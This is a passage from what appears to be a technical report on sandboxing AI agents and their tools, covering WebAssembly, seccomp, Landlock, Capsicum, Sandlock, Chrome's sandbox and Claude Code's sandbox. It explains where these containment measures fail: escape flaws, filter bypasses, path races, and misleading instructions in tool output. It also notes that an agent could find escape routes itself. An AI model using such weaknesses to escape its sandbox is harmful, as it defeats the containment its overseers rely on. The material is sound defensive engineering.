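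WebAssembly checks that each memory access stays within the program's block of memory, but not that it stays within a particular object. A C library that writes past the end of one list can therefore still overwrite the next. A malicious document might use such a bug to corrupt a file converter running in WebAssembly and falsify its output, although the converter would gain no new access to the machine.

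A WebAssembly module cannot make system calls. To affect anything outside its memory, it has to call an imported function, which the application supplies when it starts the module. If the application supplies no network function, the module cannot open a network connection, just like the Lua script without `connect`, even if the module was written in C.

The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) defines a standard set of such functions for programs that expect an operating system. Its latest major version, 0.3, appeared in June 2026. Under WASI, a program starts with access to nothing. WASI's *Security* contrasts this with Linux and Windows, where a process inherits all of its user's access. If an application needs a module to convert the files in one folder, it gives the module access to that folder, and the module has no way to refer to any other. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing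 access by default in this way, and WASI does so without Java's thousand separate checks.

The runtime and its compiler still belong to the trusted computing base. If the machine code they produce lacks a needed bounds check, validation no longer guarantees isolation. In April 2026 Wasmtime's developers fixed 12 security flaws at once, three times as many as they had announced in all of 2025. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that two were critical and could let a module escape the sandbox. The developers had found 11 of the 12 with tools based on large language models, in a three-week search that found nothing new after the second week.

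One of the critical flaws was in compiler rules that researchers had formally verified, or mathematically proved correct. The developers had since changed the rules without updating the model behind the proof. Once they updated that model, the verification flagged the same flaw. Neither critical flaw affected the combination of compiler and processor that production systems use most, which had also received the most scrutiny. That supports the 2017 paper's case for well-reviewed tools, but the search showed that language models can find flaws that years of expert review had missed. An agent in such a sandbox may be able to do the same.

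The permission layer can fail separately. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) describes a flaw in how Wasmtime confined modules to their permitted folders, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The flaw was in a function that the module was allowed to call, so correct bounds checks would not have prevented it.

### Rewriting machine code instead

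WebAssembly's approach to memory descends from software fault isolation, which Wahbe, Lucco, Anderson and Graham introduced in 1993 in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*. They wanted to run an untrusted extension inside another program's process, because switching between processes was slow. Their method works on machine code, so programmers can write the extension in any language.

The method gives the extension its own segment of addresses. Suppose every address in the segment begins with the hexadecimal digits 20. Before each write or jump whose target is not known in advance, a rewriting tool inserts instructions that replace the first two digits of the address with 20. A write aimed at 7F123456, in another part of the process, lands at 20123456 instead. It may damage the extension's own data but not the application's. The inserted instructions use processor registers that the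 rest of the extension is not allowed to change, so a jump that skips some of them still cannot produce an address outside the segment.

A separate verifier can inspect the finished code, so nobody has to trust the compiler or the rewriting tool. Guarding only writes and jumps added roughly 4% to running time on 1993 machines, while guarding reads as well added considerably more.

Like software fault isolation, WebAssembly confines a program to one region of memory, but it stops a program that tries to access memory outside that region instead of silently redirecting the access. The same WebAssembly code can run on different types of processor, whereas rewritten machine code works on only one. Google used software fault isolation to run native code in Chrome from around 2010 and later replaced that system with WebAssembly.

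### Why Lua can be restricted and Python cannot

Lua's designers meant it to run inside other applications, which makes it comparatively easy to restrict. Every global name in a Lua script is an entry in a table called the environment, and the application can supply its own table. For the word counter, that table holds only `text` and `write`. Lua's functions for opening files, starting programs and loading libraries are ordinary entries in the standard table, so a script can't use them if the application leaves them out.

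Even so, the application's developers have to know the language well. The word counter can call `gmatch`, a text-searching function that the application never supplied, because all Lua strings give access to a shared set of functions. These are harmless unless one script alters them for the scripts that run after it, so the application has to protect them. It must also withhold Lua's debugging functions and refuse precompiled scripts, because Lua does not check them the way Java checks bytecode. An environment does not stop endless loops or limit memory use, so the application needs separate limits on running time and memory.

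The Lua interpreter is a C program, and an error in it can let a script escape the sandbox even if the script is given only safe functions. An October 2025 update to Redis, a database that runs its users' Lua scripts, fixed a memory error that had been in the software for about 13 years and could let a script run native code on the server.

Standard Python also lets an application choose which names a script starts with, but this restricts the script much less. Python supports introspection, so a running program can examine its own objects and the connections between them. These connections run through the whole interpreter, so a script may be able to reach a function whose name the application has removed. To prevent this, the application would have to cut every such connection, and keep doing so as Python changed, without breaking the debuggers, testing tools and many ordinary libraries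 that depend on introspection.

Python once included a module called `rexec` for restricted execution, but its developers disabled it in 2003 because they could not make it secure. Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, later built a more elaborate sandbox called pysandbox. After others repeatedly found ways out, Stinner abandoned it in 2013 as broken by design and recommended putting the whole interpreter inside an external sandbox. The restrictions meant to keep pysandbox safe had also made it too limited for most real programs.

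C extensions can defeat a Python sandbox even without introspection. Many Python packages contain compiled C or C++ code, which runs in the same process, can use any of its memory, and is not bound by Python's rules about names. If a restricted script may import such a package, the sandbox is secure only if the package has no exploitable memory error and no function that does something the sandbox forbids.

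Another way to confine Python is to compile its interpreter into a WebAssembly module. Introspection still works there, but it can reach only objects in the module's linear memory, and the module has only the imports it was given. snarky.ca's *State of WASI support for CPython* (2026), by a developer of the standard interpreter, reports that the project has accepted a formal proposal on its WASI support. Packages with C extensions need versions compiled for WebAssembly, which many lack.

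### Which AI work fits

The 2017 paper highlighted Lua with the Torch7 library and Python with Theano, both then popular for machine learning, but warned that their C components might make them insecure. Both libraries are now obsolete. Successors such as PyTorch and JAX still use Python mainly to direct compiled code, which does the arithmetic. A language-based sandbox around the Python would not confine the compiled code.

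Compiling all of it to WebAssembly is not practical for large models either. According to Cloud Native Now's *WebAssembly 3.0 Delivers Major Performance and Language Support Upgrades*, modules could use at most 4 gigabytes of memory before version 3.0, which came out in September 2025. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 14 gigabytes. Version 3.0 allows much more memory, but a module still has no direct access to a graphics processor. The application would have to provide that access through imported functions, and the graphics driver would then become part of the attack surface.

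Short tools that an agent writes or calls fit these sandboxes much better. A function that reformats a table needs no graphics processor and few libraries. If it runs as a WebAssembly module without imports, it comes close to the 2016 ideal of a deterministic function call that changes nothing else in the world. With few exceptions, WebAssembly programs give the same result on the same input. Wasmtime also clears a module's memory after use where it can, which helps keep one test's data out of the next. When a module prints to a terminal, Wasmtime neutralises control sequences that could issue commands there, but it cannot detect text written to manipulate the model that reads the output.

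IronClaw, an open-source agent designed for security, runs tools this way. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found that its WebAssembly tools can reach only the agent's workspace folder and an allow-list of web addresses, under four broad permissions. The sandbox does not cover tools that the agent calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, so Pirch and colleagues rate IronClaw's sandboxing as partial. They warn that such a sandbox no longer gives complete protection once a tool can reach an unrestricted shell or an unfiltered channel.

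Restricted interpreters are the other option. In early 2026 the software company Pydantic released Monty, an interpreter written in Rust that runs a subset of Python and is intended for code written by models. Scripts can reach files and the network only through functions that the application supplies, so Monty resembles Lua more than standard Python. They cannot use third-party packages or most of Python's standard library. Hugging Face's agent library smolagents includes a restricted interpreter that is itself a Python program and allows only the imports that the developer has listed. The library's documentation warns developers not to treat this interpreter as a security boundary, which is consistent with the history of `rexec` and pysandbox.

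Fast start-up is a strong reason to use either kind of system when an agent makes hundreds of small tool calls. Pydantic puts Monty's start-up time at well under a millisecond, compared with about 200 milliseconds for an OS container started with Docker. Wasmtime's developers reported in 2022 that they had cut the time to start a module containing a complete JavaScript engine from about 2 milliseconds to 5 microseconds. That figure excludes compilation, which the application can do once in advance.

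Long calculations benefit less from WebAssembly's faster start-up. In *Not So Fast* (2019), Jangda and colleagues ran a standard set of demanding programs in browsers and found that the WebAssembly versions took on average 45% longer than native code in Firefox and 55% longer in Chrome. That slowdown adds about five milliseconds to a tool that runs for ten milliseconds, far less than the start-up time saved, but it adds about five hours to a ten-hour job.

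Few products for coding agents rely on language-based isolation. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) compared 22 sandboxes for agents and classified only two, Capsule and pctx, as relying on a language runtime. Capsule uses WebAssembly, while pctx combines a JavaScript runtime with an OS container. Neither provides the interactive shell that command-line coding agents need to run compilers, test suites and package managers. These are native programs that make their own system calls. Lua's environment and WebAssembly's imports cannot restrict them, so any restriction has to come from the kernel or something beneath it.

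## Process sandboxing in the operating system: seccomp and Capsicum

Process sandboxing enforces restrictions in the kernel. A process is a running program together with its memory and open files. As Anderson explained in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (2017), Unix permissions protect users from each other but not from the programs they run, so a Python script that summarises a table can also read the user's private keys.

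Linux's seccomp and FreeBSD's Capsicum follow the same pattern, which Babcock and colleagues summarised in 2017. A process starts, tells the operating system which powers it will no longer use, and only then runs risky code. It has to load its libraries and open its files before giving up the power to do so. The process must also be unable to regain the powers it gives up, or malicious code could take them back. OpenBSD's comparable mechanism, pledge, was weaker on this point when Anderson reviewed it in 2017, because a process that had kept the right to start other programs could escape its restrictions by starting one.

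Older sandboxing methods often required developers to give a program administrator rights before it could restrict itself. For example, a program needed those rights to lock itself into one folder with the Unix call `chroot`. An ordinary process can use seccomp or Capsicum on itself without them.

### Seccomp: from four system calls to filters

Seccomp, short for secure computing, has been part of Linux since 2005. Its original form, now called strict mode, permits only the four system calls listed in the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* and kills a process that makes any other. The process can `read` from and `write` to files that are already open, end itself with `_exit`, and use `sigreturn` to resume after a signal (a notification that interrupts a program).

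Strict mode suits a pure calculation that receives its data through an open file. Python regularly requests more memory from the kernel, which would kill it at the first such request. Strict mode doesn't limit running time. The confined code can use `sigreturn` to block most signals, so a parent process must send SIGKILL to stop it, because no program can block that signal.

Filter mode, which arrived with Linux 3.5 in 2012, lets a program supply its own rule. The rule is a small program in the bytecode of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a system originally built to select network packets. The process hands the filter to the kernel, and before every later system call the kernel runs the filter on four pieces of information:

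- the number of the system call
- the processor architecture, because the same number can mean different calls on different architectures
- the address of the instruction that made the call
- up to six arguments, each a plain number

The filter then returns a verdict. From the mildest to the most severe, the main ones are:

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Allow | Carries out the call. |
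| Log | Carries out the call and records it. |
| Trace or notify | Leaves the decision to another process, such as a debugger or a supervisor. |
| Error | Skips the call and returns an error number that the filter has chosen. |
| Trap | Skips the call and sends the process a signal, which its own code can handle. |
| Kill | Ends the thread or the whole process. |

A process can install several filters. The kernel runs all of them on each system call and applies the most restrictive result, so an extra filter can only tighten the sandbox. Child processes inherit the filters, which also stay in force when a process replaces itself with a different program. A small launcher can therefore confine a program that wasn't written to use seccomp.

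Because programs inherit the filter of the process that starts them, a malicious filter could affect a program that starts with administrator rights and later gives them up with a system call. The filter could skip that call and report success, so the program would keep running with those rights. Linux therefore makes an ordinary process set a flag before it installs a filter. The flag permanently stops the process and its descendants from gaining rights by starting another program.

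The Linux man-pages strongly recommend a filter that lists permitted system calls over one that lists forbidden calls. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default, and it is practical here since a list of forbidden calls goes out of date whenever Linux adds a dangerous new call.

### A filter for a Python data-analysis tool

Suppose an agent has a tool that runs model-written Python code to summarise a table. A trusted launcher starts Python, imports the analysis libraries, opens the table for reading and a results file for writing, and closes everything else. It then installs a filter and runs the model's code. In plain words, a simplified version of the filter looks like this:

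```text
architecture is not x86-64          -> kill the process
number uses the x32 convention      -> kill the process
read, write, lseek, fstat, close    -> allow
brk, mmap, munmap, futex            -> allow
exit_group                          -> allow
socket                              -> return "permission denied"
any other call                      -> kill the process
```

The first two rules stop the code from making a forbidden system call under another numbering scheme that the processor accepts. The next three let Python use its open files, manage memory, coordinate threads and exit.

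When the code reads the next part of the table, Python makes a `read` call. The call is on the filter's list, so the kernel fetches the data. When the code tries to open a network connection, Python makes a `socket` call. The kernel returns an error without running the call, and Python raises an exception that the harness can pass back to the model. Opening another file requires `openat`, which is not on the list, so the kernel kills the process.

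Returning an error for a blocked system call lets the tool continue and lets the agent see what went wrong. Killing the process is safer when a call is completely unexpected, but a single call that the developer forgot to allow ends the run.

The `socket` rule blocks only new connections. `read` and `write` work on existing network connections as well as on files, so the code could send the whole table through any connection the launcher left open. The launcher therefore closes everything it doesn't need.

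Many libraries also load some of their parts only on first use, which fails if the filter blocks `openat`, the call that opens files. The developer can import everything before applying the filter or add `openat` to the list of permitted calls, but a filter that permits `openat` cannot allow library files to be opened while blocking private keys.

### Why a filter cannot judge a file by its name

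A program that calls `openat` passes the file's name as a pointer, the address in memory where the name is stored. The filter therefore receives a number such as 140,730,000,000,000 instead of the text `table.csv`, and according to *seccomp filter*, the kernel's documentation of the feature, filters cannot follow pointers. A filter can read the argument that specifies whether a file is opened for reading or writing, so it can allow files to be opened only for reading. But then the code can read every file that its user can read.

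The Linux developers imposed this restriction to prevent a race. The threads of a process share memory, so if a checker read and approved the name `table.csv`, another thread could overwrite it with the name of a private key before the kernel read it again to open the file. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Tools of the late 1990s and early 2000s, such as systrace, did check names when a program made a system call, and in 2007 Robert Watson demonstrated that they were vulnerable to it. OpenBSD removed systrace in 2016.

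Copying the name to a safe place before checking it solves only part of the problem. While the kernel follows a path one folder at a time, another process can move a folder or redirect a symbolic link (a file that points to another file). In Anderson's words, "A path is a list of instructions, not a name." The kernel's documentation contradicts Anderson's claim that seccomp filters can test filenames, but the objection that a path can change applies to any check that is separate from the lookup.

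Landlock, which was added to Linux in 2021, makes the check part of the kernel's own file access. As Salaün explains in *Landlock* (2026), a process creates a set of rules, states which kinds of action they cover, adds the exceptions it needs and enforces the set on itself. For the Python tool, the exceptions could be reading and executing files under `/usr`, reading files in the data folder and writing files in the results folder. The developer can now allow `openat` in the seccomp filter, because Landlock decides which files the call may open. Swapping the name at the last moment doesn't bypass the rules, because they apply to whichever file the kernel reaches.

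Landlock's restrictions are also permanent and pass to child processes. A process can stack up to 16 sets of rules, and it can open a file only if every set allows it. However, Salaün notes that the kernel checks read and write permission when a process opens a file, not at each later `read` or `write`. Files the launcher opened before enforcing the rules therefore remain usable.

Landlock can restrict network connections too, but only by port number. Permission to use port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, covers every server that listens on it.

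The protection also depends on the age of the kernel. Landlock's interface added rules for TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, in version 4, for UDP in version 10, and for administrator privileges in version 12. Salaün advises programs to apply whatever the running kernel supports and carry on without the rest. This makes sense for a photo viewer, where some protection is better than none. In a test of a possibly dangerous agent, the same policy could leave one machine with a weaker sandbox than another without anyone noticing.

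### Capsicum and the loss of global names

Capsicum restricts the names a process can use, whereas seccomp restricts the system calls it can make. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) presented it as an extension to FreeBSD, a Unix system. A process enters capability mode by calling `cap_enter`, which makes the kernel set a flag on the process that nothing can clear and that all its descendants inherit.

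In capability mode, a process can no longer use global names, which any process can normally use to refer to something it doesn't already hold. File paths, process numbers and network addresses are global names. The kernel also exposes about 3,000 system settings by name, and Capsicum left only about 30 of them available.

That leaves file descriptors, the numbers that the kernel returns for open files and connections. A process cannot gain access by guessing a number, because the kernel looks it up in a separate list for each process. In ordinary Unix, however, a process that opened a file only for reading may still be able to use the descriptor to change the file's permissions.

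Capsicum lets a program wrap a file descriptor in a capability, which records exactly what the holder may do with the object the descriptor refers to. In 2010 there were about 60 possible rights, such as reading, writing and moving to another position in the file. A process can derive a weaker capability from a stronger one, but never the reverse.

A capability can also refer to a folder. Its holder can open files in that folder and its subfolders, but the kernel rejects absolute paths. In the 2010 design, it also rejects any path containing `..`, which means the parent folder. Watson and colleagues considered allowing `..` as long as the path stayed inside the original folder, but rejected this because two cooperating sandboxes could rearrange the folders during a lookup and bypass the check.

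These rules need few checks. One function in the FreeBSD kernel handles every path lookup and another turns every descriptor into the object behind it, so the designers put the main restrictions in those two functions. They also changed the second function so that any kernel code calling it had to state which rights it needed, and the compiler reported any code that didn't. Java's Security Manager, by contrast, relied on checks in more than a thousand methods.

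Some programs still need a global name after they enter capability mode, for example to find a server's address. They can send a request over a channel opened in advance to a helper process outside the sandbox, which returns an answer or an open descriptor. FreeBSD later collected common helpers in a library called Casper. Each helper belongs to the trusted computing base, because a helper that opens any file on request would undo the sandbox.

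### The same Python tool under Capsicum

On FreeBSD, the launcher for the data-analysis tool would work as follows:

1. It imports the libraries and opens the table and the results file.
2. It limits the table's descriptor to reading and moving within the file, and the results file's descriptor to writing.
3. It closes all other descriptors and calls `cap_enter`.
4. It runs the model's code.

Reading the table works as before. Opening a private key fails because the code can no longer use paths. The code may still be able to create a network socket, but it cannot connect the socket to anything because a server's address is a global name. The seccomp filter would have blocked the code from creating the socket.

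If the analysis needs a hundred tables, the launcher can pass a read-only capability for their folder. The code can then open any of them but nothing outside the folder. A seccomp filter cannot enforce this rule without Landlock.

Libraries that load late are again a problem. Python's `import` statement finds files by their paths, which no longer work. The developer has to import everything first or change Python to search from an open folder.

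Watson and colleagues met the same difficulty when they adapted four real programs:

| Program | Change to the code | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| tcpdump, which displays network traffic | Two lines to enter capability mode, around ten in total | It could still read the user's key presses, and looking up server names failed until a helper did it. |
| dhclient, which obtains a network address | Two lines | Descriptors it already held still let it write arbitrary log messages and change its address records. |
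| gzip, which compresses files | 409 lines, about 16% more code | The chosen compression level never reached the sandboxed part, so it used the wrong one. |
| Chromium, the browser behind Chrome | About 100 lines | This was enough only because the browser was already split into separate processes. |

The gzip error first appeared as a surprising gain in speed. The compiler did not detect it because the setting existed in both processes, and the program had only failed to copy its value from one to the other. Splitting a program into parts that exchange messages is harder than adding two lines, and Watson and colleagues called this difficulty the largest problem with their approach.

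Capsicum added little overhead. On the hardware of the time, entering capability mode took 1.2 microseconds, and simple operations on a capability took about 0.06 microseconds longer than on an ordinary descriptor. Sandboxed gzip took an extra 2.4 milliseconds per run because it started a separate process. For files of about 512 kilobytes, its run time was within 5% of the normal version's.

### Filtering requests or handing over objects

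Seccomp restricts a process by the system calls it makes, while Capsicum restricts it by the capabilities it already holds. Unix often has several calls that do the same thing, so a seccomp filter can block one and miss another. Anderson gives a short filter that refuses `open` but permits `openat`, which can open the same files. Capsicum avoids this problem because it checks access in the lookup function that both calls use.

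Such lists can also fail when a library changes. Programs usually make system calls through functions in the C library, which choose the call. The library's function for opening files used `open` until version 2.26, which switched to `openat`. A filter that allowed `open` but not `openat` would then have broken working programs, and one that blocked only `open` would no longer have stopped programs that use the library from opening files.

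Anderson, who helped design Capsicum, is not a neutral judge, and the comparison understates some of seccomp's advantages. A launcher can apply a seccomp filter to an unmodified program, whereas most programs stop working in Capsicum's capability mode until a developer adapts them. A filter is also a separate document that an auditor can read. Capsicum's policy is spread through the program's code, and Watson and colleagues acknowledged that this leaves no easily accessible specification to analyse.

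Landlock has narrowed the gap since Anderson wrote. It lets an ordinary Linux process confine itself to a few folders, which in 2017 required administrator rights or a helper program that had them. But Landlock checks permission to read or write only when a process opens a file, whereas Capsicum checks a capability's rights at every use. A Capsicum launcher can therefore also limit what the code does with a file that is already open.

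### The shared kernel

With either mechanism, every permitted call runs in the host's kernel. When the Python tool reads its table, the kernel runs its code for handling files, the disk format and the disk itself, all with full control of the machine. If that code contains an exploitable bug, the sandbox doesn't prevent the attack, because it permits the call. An attacker who takes over the kernel can remove the restrictions on every process.

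shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) puts the Linux kernel at roughly 340 system calls and tens of millions of lines of code. A strict filter makes much of this code unreachable and so reduces the attack surface considerably. The trusted computing base hardly shrinks, because the kernel is a single program without internal walls, and a bug anywhere in the reachable part can expose the whole. *seccomp filter* is blunt about the consequence: "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It describes filtering as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

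Covert channels such as the load on the machine also remain, and a program that can measure time precisely is better able to receive signals through them. Seccomp cannot reliably hide the time from confined processes, because on many systems Linux lets programs read the clock from their own memory without making a system call that the filter could block.

### Which AI work fits

Process sandboxing is attractive for agents because their code runs natively at almost full speed, with extra overhead only on system calls. It needs no special processor features and no second operating system. It also confines the shells, compilers and test suites that a WebAssembly module cannot run.

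According to shayon.dev, the coding tool Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp on Linux. Its agent can write to the open project and to temporary files, but needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. The sandboxed agent interrupted users about 40% less often than one that needed approval for every command. The post describes the threat on a developer's own machine as a helpful but sometimes careless agent, not one that attacks the kernel. This distinction may not last, because tools based on language models have already found escape routes in Wasmtime that human experts had missed.

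Data-science libraries are harder to run under a strict filter. They start threads, inspect the processor, create temporary files and load compiled code, and an update may change which calls they make. Linux man-pages warns that a filter can cause failures in rarely used parts of a program, which testing may miss. A training run could therefore work for days and then fail when it first saves a checkpoint. Developers tend to respond by permitting more calls, which enlarges the attack surface again. Work on a graphics processor also needs access to its driver, which is another large attack surface.

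Capsicum is largely confined to FreeBSD, which has limited support for AI accelerators, and most machine-learning software targets Linux. Linux's mechanisms are therefore the realistic choice for running the agent's own tools. Capsicum could still protect a small service alongside the AI system, such as a program that parses logs or inspects incoming files.

### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines these Linux mechanisms in a sandbox for agents on developers' machines. It needs no administrator rights or software image. The kernel uses Landlock and a seccomp filter to enforce rules that are known before a program starts, such as which folders it may read. A supervisor process handles decisions that depend on what the program does, such as which server it contacts.

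The supervisor uses seccomp's notify verdict. Suppose the Python tool may contact only one server:

1. Sandlock looks up the server's address once, before the tool starts, so that nobody can later redirect the name to another machine.
2. When the tool tries to connect, the filter pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the requested address from the tool's memory and compares its copy with the permitted one.
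4. If they match, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address and a duplicate of the tool's socket. Otherwise it refuses.

The kernel never rereads the address from the tool's memory, so if another thread changes it after the check, the change has no effect. This prevents the race that defeated systrace and lets Sandlock control access to individual servers, which Landlock cannot do. Sandlock can also restrict which web pages a program requests, but for encrypted traffic this works only if the program trusts a certificate that lets Sandlock read the connection.

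Sandlock can hold back a program's changes to files until the user accepts or discards them. It can also divide a task into stages with different permissions, so that one stage reads private data without network access and another uses the network without seeing the data. Each stage can still influence the next through what it passes on. Salaün advises a best-effort approach, but Sandlock refuses to start if the kernel's version of Landlock is too old, so in practice it needs Linux 6.12 or later.

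Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on one workstation with six processor cores:

| Test | Without a sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Writes to a Redis database, per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Exchanging a small network message | 20 microseconds | 55 microseconds when the supervisor checks each message | 19 microseconds |

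The extra 35 microseconds per message would matter for a busy database with rules for individual servers, but not for an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply. Python, Node, make and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders, though Wang and Zheng have not yet studied a wider range of tools.

They also ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file, contacting a server that was not on the list and starting too many processes. Sandlock gave the intended result each time. These checks show that it applies its rules to straightforward requests, but none was an attempt to break the sandbox. The supervisor also adds to the trusted computing base. It is part of a program of about 7,000 lines that is too new to have the long record of expert review that Babcock and colleagues wanted.

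Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock is not meant to stop attacks through kernel vulnerabilities or side channels (leaks through by-products of a computation), attackers who already hold special privileges on the machine, or deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. For hostile programs from different customers on the same machine, they recommend microVMs, which give each program its own kernel.

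## The Chrome sandbox, OS containers and gVisor

Developers build larger sandboxes out of process restrictions like seccomp. The best-known example is the Chrome browser, which has had a sandbox since its launch. The Chromium Blog (2008) explained at the time that the sandbox should prevent even an attacker who ran their own code in the browser from reading or changing the user's files.

### One web page in Chrome

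Chrome splits its work between processes with very different privileges. The browser process manages windows, cookies and saved passwords, and has the same access as the user who started it. Renderer processes interpret web pages and have almost no access to anything. Chromium's design document *Sandbox* calls the browser process a broker, a privileged process that carries out approved requests for restricted ones.

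Suppose the user opens a webmail page:

1. The browser process starts a renderer, restricts it and passes it the page.
2. The renderer parses the page, decodes its images and runs its JavaScript. This is the dangerous part, because a stranger may have written the page, and the code that handles it is large and mostly in C++.
3. The page's script needs its cookies, which the renderer cannot read from the disk. The renderer sends a message to the browser process.
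4. The browser process checks whether this renderer may have those cookies and sends them back.

Chrome's designers assume that the renderer is running an attacker's code almost from the moment it starts. On Windows, the renderer checks some requests against the sandbox's rules before sending them to the broker, but only to avoid pointless messages. Security depends on the broker's own check.

This makes the messages the main attack surface. Chromium's *IPC Reviews* compares the browser process to a kernel and the messages to its system calls. Its example is a function that returns the cookies for any web address it receives. The function seems to work because a normal renderer requests only the cookies for the page it is showing, but a renderer that an attacker controls could request the cookies for the user's bank. The broker therefore has to rely on its own record of which page the renderer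 holds. It also has to check the form of each message, for example that a point in space arrives as three numbers.

Chromium's developers send every new message type through a security review. Chrome for Developers' *The Chromium Chronicle #5* also tells them to parse untrusted data in a sandboxed process, rather than with C++ code in the browser process. Flaws still get through, and in May 2026 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8580* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, listed a memory error in the message system that could let a web page escape the sandbox. The error was rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

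### The restrictions on Windows, Linux and macOS

Chrome uses whatever restrictions each operating system offers. On Windows there are four main ones:

- **A restricted token.** Windows decides what a process may open by looking at its token, a record of the user and groups it acts for. Chrome disables nearly everything in the renderer's token, so Windows refuses access to almost every existing file. The browser process opens what the renderer needs and passes it over, as the Capsicum launcher did.
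- **A job object.** This stops the renderer from starting other processes, using the clipboard or changing system settings. It could also limit processor time and memory, but Chrome doesn't use it for that.
- **A separate desktop.** Programs with windows on the same Windows desktop can send each other messages without any security check, so Chrome puts its renderers on an invisible desktop of their own.
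- **A low integrity level.** Windows stops a process from writing to objects with a higher level than its own. The other three restrictions already cover most of this, and Chrome keeps it as a backup.

Windows has no general equivalent of a seccomp filter. The Chromium project acknowledges that there is no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling system services. However, newer versions of Windows let Chrome block the large group of calls that handle windows and graphics.

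Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes the two layers of Chrome's sandbox on Linux. The first consists mainly of namespaces, each of which gives a process a private view of one kind of resource, such as the network or the list of running processes. The renderer gets a network namespace with no connection, a process namespace in which it cannot see other programs, and an empty folder in place of the disk. The second layer is a seccomp filter, which stops the renderer from reaching most of the kernel's code.

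Chrome needs both namespaces and a system-call filter because it is hard to tell from a list of allowed calls what a process can do with them. Two processes may run under different filters, and a harmless-looking call such as `open` can sometimes let one interfere with the other. Namespaces prevent this by hiding the processes from each other. The filter is still needed to protect the kernel, which namespaces don't do.

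macOS has a built-in system called Seatbelt, which takes a profile written in a small rule language. This one lets a process read a single project folder and do nothing else:

```text
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read* (subpath "/Users/ana/project"))
```

Apple publishes no documentation for its sandbox profile language. Chrome used to let each new process load Apple's libraries before it applied a profile, because nobody knew which resources those libraries opened. *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc*, by the Chromium developers kerrnel and rsesek, explains why this changed. The processes were unprotected while they loaded, and an update from Apple could enlarge the attack surface without anyone at Chromium noticing. Now a tiny program applies the profile before loading everything else. However, an Apple update may now break Chrome, because the sandbox will block a library that needs to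 open a new file.

### Site isolation

For years, Chrome could put pages from different sites into the same renderer process. A malicious page that took over its renderer could read the user's webmail if it was in the same process, without leaving the sandbox. The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown made this worse, because they can leak a process's memory even when the browser has no bug. *Site Isolation* (Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) concluded that running different sites in one process was no longer safe.

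Since version 67, Chrome on desktop computers has therefore locked each renderer to one site. If a shop's page contains a payment form from a bank, the form runs in a separate process. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, the browser process tracks which site each renderer is locked to and rejects requests for another site's data. Chrome also blocks web pages and data files from other sites before they reach the renderer. Many pages load images and scripts from other sites, so Chrome has to let those through, and a hijacked renderer may still be able to read another site's images.

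The extra processes increased Chrome's memory use by about 10–13% when Google introduced the feature, according to a Google statement quoted by Chrome Unboxed. Phones have less memory, so on Android Chrome isolates only some sites, mainly those where the user logs in. It isolates none on devices with less than 2 gigabytes of memory.

### What an AI container can borrow from Chrome

Chrome's split by trust carries over well to AI systems, with the harness corresponding to the browser process and the sandbox to the renderer. Anthropic and OpenAI already use this division. Chrome's example also suggests keeping the program that answers the sandbox's requests as small as possible. Site isolation supports giving each task or customer a separate sandbox, as Inspect does for test cases, because tasks that share a sandbox can read each other's data without escaping it.

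Many agents don't even separate the code that processes input from the code that checks file access. Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents, including IronClaw, and found that all of them ran both at the same privilege level. An attacker who takes over the input code can therefore bypass the checks.

Chrome's tightest restrictions on renderers would not work for coding agents, because a renderer has an unusually narrow job. It never needs a shell, so Chrome can forbid it to start any other program. A coding agent constantly starts compilers, test suites and package managers, and changes the files they work on. Its sandbox therefore has to permit most of what Chrome forbids, which increases the attack surface.

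Messages from an agent's sandbox are also harder to check than those in Chrome. Chrome's broker can check that a cookie belongs to the right site, but an agent's sandbox returns free text, such as an error message or the contents of a downloaded file, which the harness passes to the model. No check can reliably rule out instructions in that text that will mislead the model.

### Local sandboxes for coding agents

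Coding agents usually run on a developer's own computer, which also holds the developer's files and passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first requested approval for every shell command, file change and network connection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. Anthropic then added a sandbox for shell commands, which reduced the number of requests by 84%, and published the sandbox's code as sandbox-runtime.

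Suppose Claude Code runs `npm install` on Linux to download a project's packages:

1. A small tool called bubblewrap, which creates namespaces without administrator rights, starts the command. The command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and it can read most of the disk.
2. The command's network namespace has no connection to the outside. Its traffic can reach only an egress proxy that runs outside the sandbox.
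3. npm finds the proxy's address in its settings and requests a connection to the package registry.
4. The proxy compares the registry's name with a list of permitted domains, which starts empty. If the name is new, the user decides, or in automatic mode a classifier does.
5. The proxy looks up the address. It refuses names that lead only to the machine itself or to certain other local addresses, such as the one where cloud machines offer information about themselves. Otherwise it makes the connection.

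Programs that ignore the proxy settings cannot connect at all, so they cannot avoid the check that way. This also breaks plain `ssh` and most database clients.

The sandbox also protects some files inside the project folder, including Claude Code's own settings and the scripts that Git runs automatically. Otherwise a command could edit one of these files, and Claude Code or Git would later run the attacker's code outside the sandbox.

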